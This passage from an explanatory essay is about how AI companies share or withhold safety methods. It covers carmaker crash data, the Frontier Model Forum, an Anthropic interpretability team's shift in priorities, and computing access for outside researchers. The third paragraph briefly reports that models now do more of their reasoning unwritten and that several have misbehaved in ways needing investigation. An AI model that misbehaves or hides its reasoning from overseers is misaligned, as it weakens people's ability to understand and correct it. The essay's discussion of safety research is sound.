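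Carmakers have behaved similarly. The 2025 post cites a study by Sandhaus and colleagues, which found that some developers of self-driving cars were reluctant to share crash data because they treated their knowledge of safety as a competitive advantage. When companies withhold this data, each has to learn from its own accidents what another already knows. AI companies that hide safety methods may likewise duplicate one another's work, and a rival may release a more capable model without a precaution it would have adopted had it known about it.

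Companies could share such methods with each other privately. This would give up the commercial advantage, but it would keep capability insights from the public and avoid bad publicity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, exists partly for this purpose and has arranged an agreement among its members. But the full agreement isn't public, and one writer who had recommended the forum in a post conceded that this was premature after a reader asked how independent it was. Ideas also spread through informal talk between companies in the same city, though they are unlikely to reach developers in China this way.

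A company's needs affect what its researchers study as well as what they publish. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand completely how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, and several have misbehaved in ways that the company needs to investigate and explain to the public. By Hobbhahn and Chan's criteria, this work is safer to publish than a general theory of neural networks. But an explanation of why one Claude model misbehaved may give other developers less to reuse than such a theory would.

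Outside researchers can fill some of the gaps, but large experiments require computing power that few universities can afford, and some require access to unreleased models. Companies could set aside part of their computing power for independent safety researchers who are free to publish what they find, including problems without solutions. The companies would still choose which models to make available, so this would work best if they didn't also choose the researchers.
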